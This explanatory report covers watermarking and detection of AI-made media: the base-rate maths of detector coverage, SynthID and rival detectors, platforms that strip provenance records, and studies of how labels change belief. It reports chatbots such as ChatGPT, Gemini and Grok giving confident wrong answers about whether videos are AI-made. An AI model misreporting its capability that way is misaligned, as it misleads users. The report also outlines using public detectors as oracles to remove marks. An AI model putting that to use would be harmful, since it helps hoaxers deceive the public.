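The share of synthetic content that comes from generators with marks limits what any detector can show. Suppose that 20% of the files a newsroom receives are synthetic, that 60% of those come from generators that mark their output, and that detectors find 95% of the marks. These are round numbers for illustration. Of 1,000 files, 200 are synthetic and 120 of them carry marks. The detectors find 114. The other 86 synthetic files test clean, and so do practically all of the 800 genuine ones. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a file is synthetic from 20% to

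86 / 886 ≈ 9.7%.

If *s* is the share of files that are synthetic, *m* the share of those that carry marks and *T* the share of marks that detectors find, the chance that a clean file is synthetic is

*s*(1 − *mT*) / (1 − *smT*),

leaving out the small effect of false positives. The table keeps *s* at 20%.

| Share of synthetic files that carry marks | Detectors find 70% of marks | Detectors find 95% of marks |
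|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| 60% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

Better detectors make hardly any difference when coverage is low. At 60% coverage, even a perfect detector would only reduce the chance that a file with a clean result is synthetic to 9.1%. Getting more generators to add marks would help far more. If coverage rose to 90% and the detectors got no better, that chance would fall to 3.5%.

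A positive result doesn't depend on coverage in this way. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about one false flag among the 800 genuine files, compared with 114 correct flags.

The 60% is also an average over everyone who uses AI, including people who don't intend to deceive anyone. Someone planning a hoax can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. If only 10% of the synthetic files in the newsroom's inbox came from generators that do, a clean result would lower the chance that a file is synthetic from 20% to about 18%.

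## Who checks the marks on AI content

The newsroom in that example ran every file through a detector, but most people who see a picture online don't. Similarly, few buyers of medicine in India or Nigeria texted the code on the pack. A mark can still help them if a fact-checker finds it and publishes the result, or if the platform that shows the picture detects it and adds a label.

### Google's public detector

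Google's SynthID Detector opened to the public in October 2026. People sign in to a website and upload a picture, video or sound recording. Rijo counts 20 accepted file formats, none of them for text, so the public still can't test writing for Gemini's watermark.

The site gives one of two answers. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. For video and sound, the site also shows which segments carry the signal. "Watermark not detected" means only that the detector didn't confidently find a signal, so the file may still be AI-made. According to Google's notes for users, the detector in very rare cases responds to a file that never had a watermark, but the notes give no error rates.

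Google's detection tool has daily limits, and its terms forbid bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. Google confirmed to Simons (2026), for *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that people can sign in only with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. A journalist who wants to test a leaked picture therefore has to upload it to Google under a named account.

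Google has also built checks into Search, the Gemini app and Chrome, which handle more than 1 million requests a day, according to Kitson (2026), in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*. Google's reported total of marked images and videos grew by about 170 billion over the past year, or roughly 470 million a day. That is one check for every 470 new marked items, or about 0.2%, close to the "fraction of one percent" that PharmaSecure reported for its medicine codes in India. The comparison is rough because Google's total may count video frames separately and many of the files people check have no mark.

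A low rate of checking does less harm with pictures than with medicines, because a positive test on one picture holds for every copy, while testing one medicine pack tells a buyer little about the next. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* credits Snopes fact-checkers with exposing the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell on 8 July 2026. By then the picture had spread quickly on Reddit and X, and many people who saw it there may never have seen the correction.

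### Detectors from other companies

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, compared the tools that several companies offered in September (EBU, 2026). The table adds Google's October opening and Anthropic's text detector to that comparison.

| Detector | Who can use it | What it covers | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone with a suitable account | Images, video and sound from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Google's check missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image |
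| OpenAI | Anyone | Still images and sound from OpenAI | No video |
| Meta | Anyone (preview) | Images, video and sound from Meta | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| TikTok | Anyone (preview) | Images and video from TikTok, CapCut and related apps | Weak on files that have lost metadata |
| Anthropic's text detector | Approved organisations | Text from Claude | Short, paraphrased or translated passages |

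The failure on a photograph of a screen matters because the EU's code treats filming a screen as typical processing that marks should survive. Reuters found in July that Meta's tool had trouble with cropped pictures, a more basic problem because people crop pictures all the time. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

Many companies had no detector when laws in Europe and California began to require one. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose tools had enough users to fall under California's law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator. These tests were unusually easy because each company was looking for its own mark.

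Google's portal saves fact-checkers some visits to separate sites, because until October the Gemini app recognised only Google's output and OpenAI's site only OpenAI's.

### Open and closed detectors

A public detector also helps attackers, because it gives them the kind of oracle that Felten's group had in the music industry's challenge. Google's limits slow down attacks that need many queries. The Gemini app allowed about ten image checks a day in March 2026, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. At that rate, an attacker who needed 1,000 queries to wear down a mark would take 100 days with one account, or one day with 100 accounts. The portal also gives no score for a picture, so each query reveals little. Its answers for video and sound reveal more, because an attacker can see which segments still carry the mark and rework only those.

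These limits do much less against someone with a removal tool that works without a detector, such as MarkNull. That person needs the portal only to confirm the result, which takes one query per picture.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview, and organisations had to apply for access. Anthropic lists eligible groups including regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and selected companies that have to check the marks on their own Claude output. It plans to widen access over time. Anyone can already use a free tool to check the signed records on files that Claude made. Making that tool public carries little risk, because being able to verify a signature doesn't help anyone forge one.

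Keeping the text detector closed doesn't stop anyone from removing the watermark by rewriting the whole text, and it keeps out some people with a good reason to check. A university can apply for access, but a student it accuses of using Claude can't run her essay through the detector or test whether it flags something she wrote without AI.

A closed detector also makes it hard for outsiders to test whether platforms preserve a mark. In October 2025, The Washington Post studied what social networks did to a marked video. OpenAI had a detector for the video's hidden watermark but kept it for internal use.

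### Contradictory and false results

Even when the public can query a detector, only the company can explain a strange result. In January 2026 the homeland security secretary posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong crying. Reporters asked Gemini to test the White House version for SynthID, as The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) recounts. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably made or altered the picture, and The Intercept published a story based on that result.

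A few hours later, Gemini called the same picture an authentic photograph, without mentioning SynthID. In a third test, it reported that according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture. Google could not reproduce the first answer and did not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether the first test gave a false alarm or the third missed a real watermark. The picture was certainly false, since the White House did not dispute that someone had doctored it, but the tests did not establish whose tool was used.

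*Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a reproducible fault that the fact-checking site Lead Stories found in Gemini in July. If a user uploaded several files in one chat and asked about each, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for all the others. Schenk tested this with real and AI-made photographs and videos in four separate chats, and it happened every time. Google fixed the fault by 16 July. Until then, someone could have uploaded a real photograph, followed it with a fake, and obtained an authentic chat in which Gemini cleared the fake. Schenk doesn't report that anyone did this.

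Schenk suspected that the fault arose because Google had put the detector inside a chatbot, which has to pass on the result correctly. A separate website avoids that step. Chatbots can also mislead people who ask about files the chatbots cannot test. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about AI-made videos. The share of tests in which the chatbot admitted it could not detect AI content was only 2.5% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok, and they more often gave a confident wrong answer.

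All these errors came from genuine tools, but a hoaxer could also set up an imitation detector or edit a screenshot of a result. Counterfeiters of medicine reportedly printed their own verification numbers on fake packs. Neither fake detectors nor edited screenshots seem to be well documented for AI content. But a screenshot takes only minutes to edit, and because each company runs its own checking site, few people are likely to know which addresses are real.

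### What platforms do with the marks

Social networks could automatically check every upload and put a label where viewers would see it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which reporters made a video in OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had a provenance record naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, with a note in the description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Viewers had to click through to see the note.

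Several of these platforms ignored the C2PA standard even though their owners had promoted it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

The same month, Indicator published a larger test. Over three weeks it posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the best rate for images, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. An Adobe director who works on the standard told Indicator that some platforms read the records but use them only internally.

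Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved. Results also varied with the generator and the device used for the upload.

Some of the failures occurred because companies record an image's AI origin in different places. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator records it in a standard photo metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA record, and Pinterest recognised OpenAI's version but not Google's. Better coordination could fix this without advances in watermarking.

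A platform may also let the uploader decide whether to label AI content. On 17 February 2026 Young and colleagues made an image with a provenance record in Microsoft Designer and posted it on several networks. LinkedIn automatically displayed a small icon that opened the record when clicked. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label when the uploader chose to add one, which someone planning to deceive would not do. LinkedIn had removed the record from the Post's video four months earlier, but Microsoft's test used a still image, so the difference may reflect the file type as well as progress.

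None of these testers tried to hide a mark, so their results show how often marks go unseen even without an attack. If a hoaxer posts a marked video with its provenance record intact, the platform may well remove the record. California passed a law in October 2025 that will require large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available", which addresses the problem more directly than the EU's duties on providers.

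### How labels change what people believe

People generally understand a plain label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which participants correctly linked the terms "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" to AI content but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. In a comparison of ten label designs, all ten made participants think that AI had made or edited the content, but participants trusted some designs more than others.

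Labels have a modest effect on belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which some people saw a post with a label on its AI-made image and others saw it without the label. The label reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 puts the typical person who saw the label at about the 40th percentile of those who didn't. The label had less effect on whether people said they would share the post, with drops of 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

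Labels may matter even less for written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, how accurate people thought the message was, or their willingness to share it.

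Another study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), did find an effect on text. It used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in many online studies. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw the same article without one. Those who saw the label thought the article was less accurate, but the label had few wider effects.

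Part of the difference may come from how much readers had to take on trust. People can judge an argument for paying athletes on its merits, whoever wrote it, but they usually have to trust the facts in a news article. Photographs depend on trust even more, since a picture of a senator in a hospital bed is evidence only if a camera took it. If that is right, labels are most useful on images, sound and video presented as records of real events.

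These experiments also showed the label directly to people who had agreed to take part. On a real platform, viewers may scroll past the label without noticing it or have to open a description to find it. It is unclear how often people open a full provenance record, which usually takes at least one more click.

### Side effects on true and unlabelled content

A label saying that an image was made with AI can make people doubt a true claim the image illustrates. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* points out that one earlier comparison of label wordings used only images that were both AI-made and misleading, so it couldn't show how labels affect honest posts with AI illustrations or false posts with real photographs. An experiment summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) covered both cases. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. But participants also became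 more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images.

The added trust in unlabelled posts is a form of the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research in which warnings on disputed content made items without warnings seem more credible, even if the researchers had explained how they chose which items to label.

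If platforms labelled most AI content, viewers could reasonably trust unlabelled posts somewhat more. Suppose that 20 posts in every 100 are synthetic and all come from the tools that Indicator used in March. At LinkedIn's labelling rate, about 7 synthetic posts would have no label, and an unlabelled post would have just under an 8% chance of being synthetic. At Instagram's rate, 17 would have no label and the chance would be about 18%, so close to the 20% for all posts that a viewer would learn almost nothing from a missing label. Generators that add no marks would raise both percentages. Most viewers have no way of knowing whether a platform labels most AI content or only a little.

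In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which the same review describes, people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Being told that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Viewers on most social networks are in that situation, since they know that some of the content is synthetic.

More detail may reduce the harm to honest users of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to an AI-made news image when the publisher said it was used to protect someone's privacy than when the publisher cited cost or disclosed the use of AI without giving a reason. Even with the privacy explanation, people trusted the organisation less than when it used a photograph. A provenance record could hold such an explanation, but a short label on a feed usually has no room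 for it.

The experiments provide less evidence about the effects of wrong labels. The EEG and eye-tracking paper notes that studies of source labels usually give participants only human-made items, so they can't separate the effect of the label from that of the real source. But participants believed true claims less when the images with them were labelled, which suggests that an adversary who got an AI label onto a genuine photograph would somewhat discredit it, even among viewers with no other reason to doubt it.
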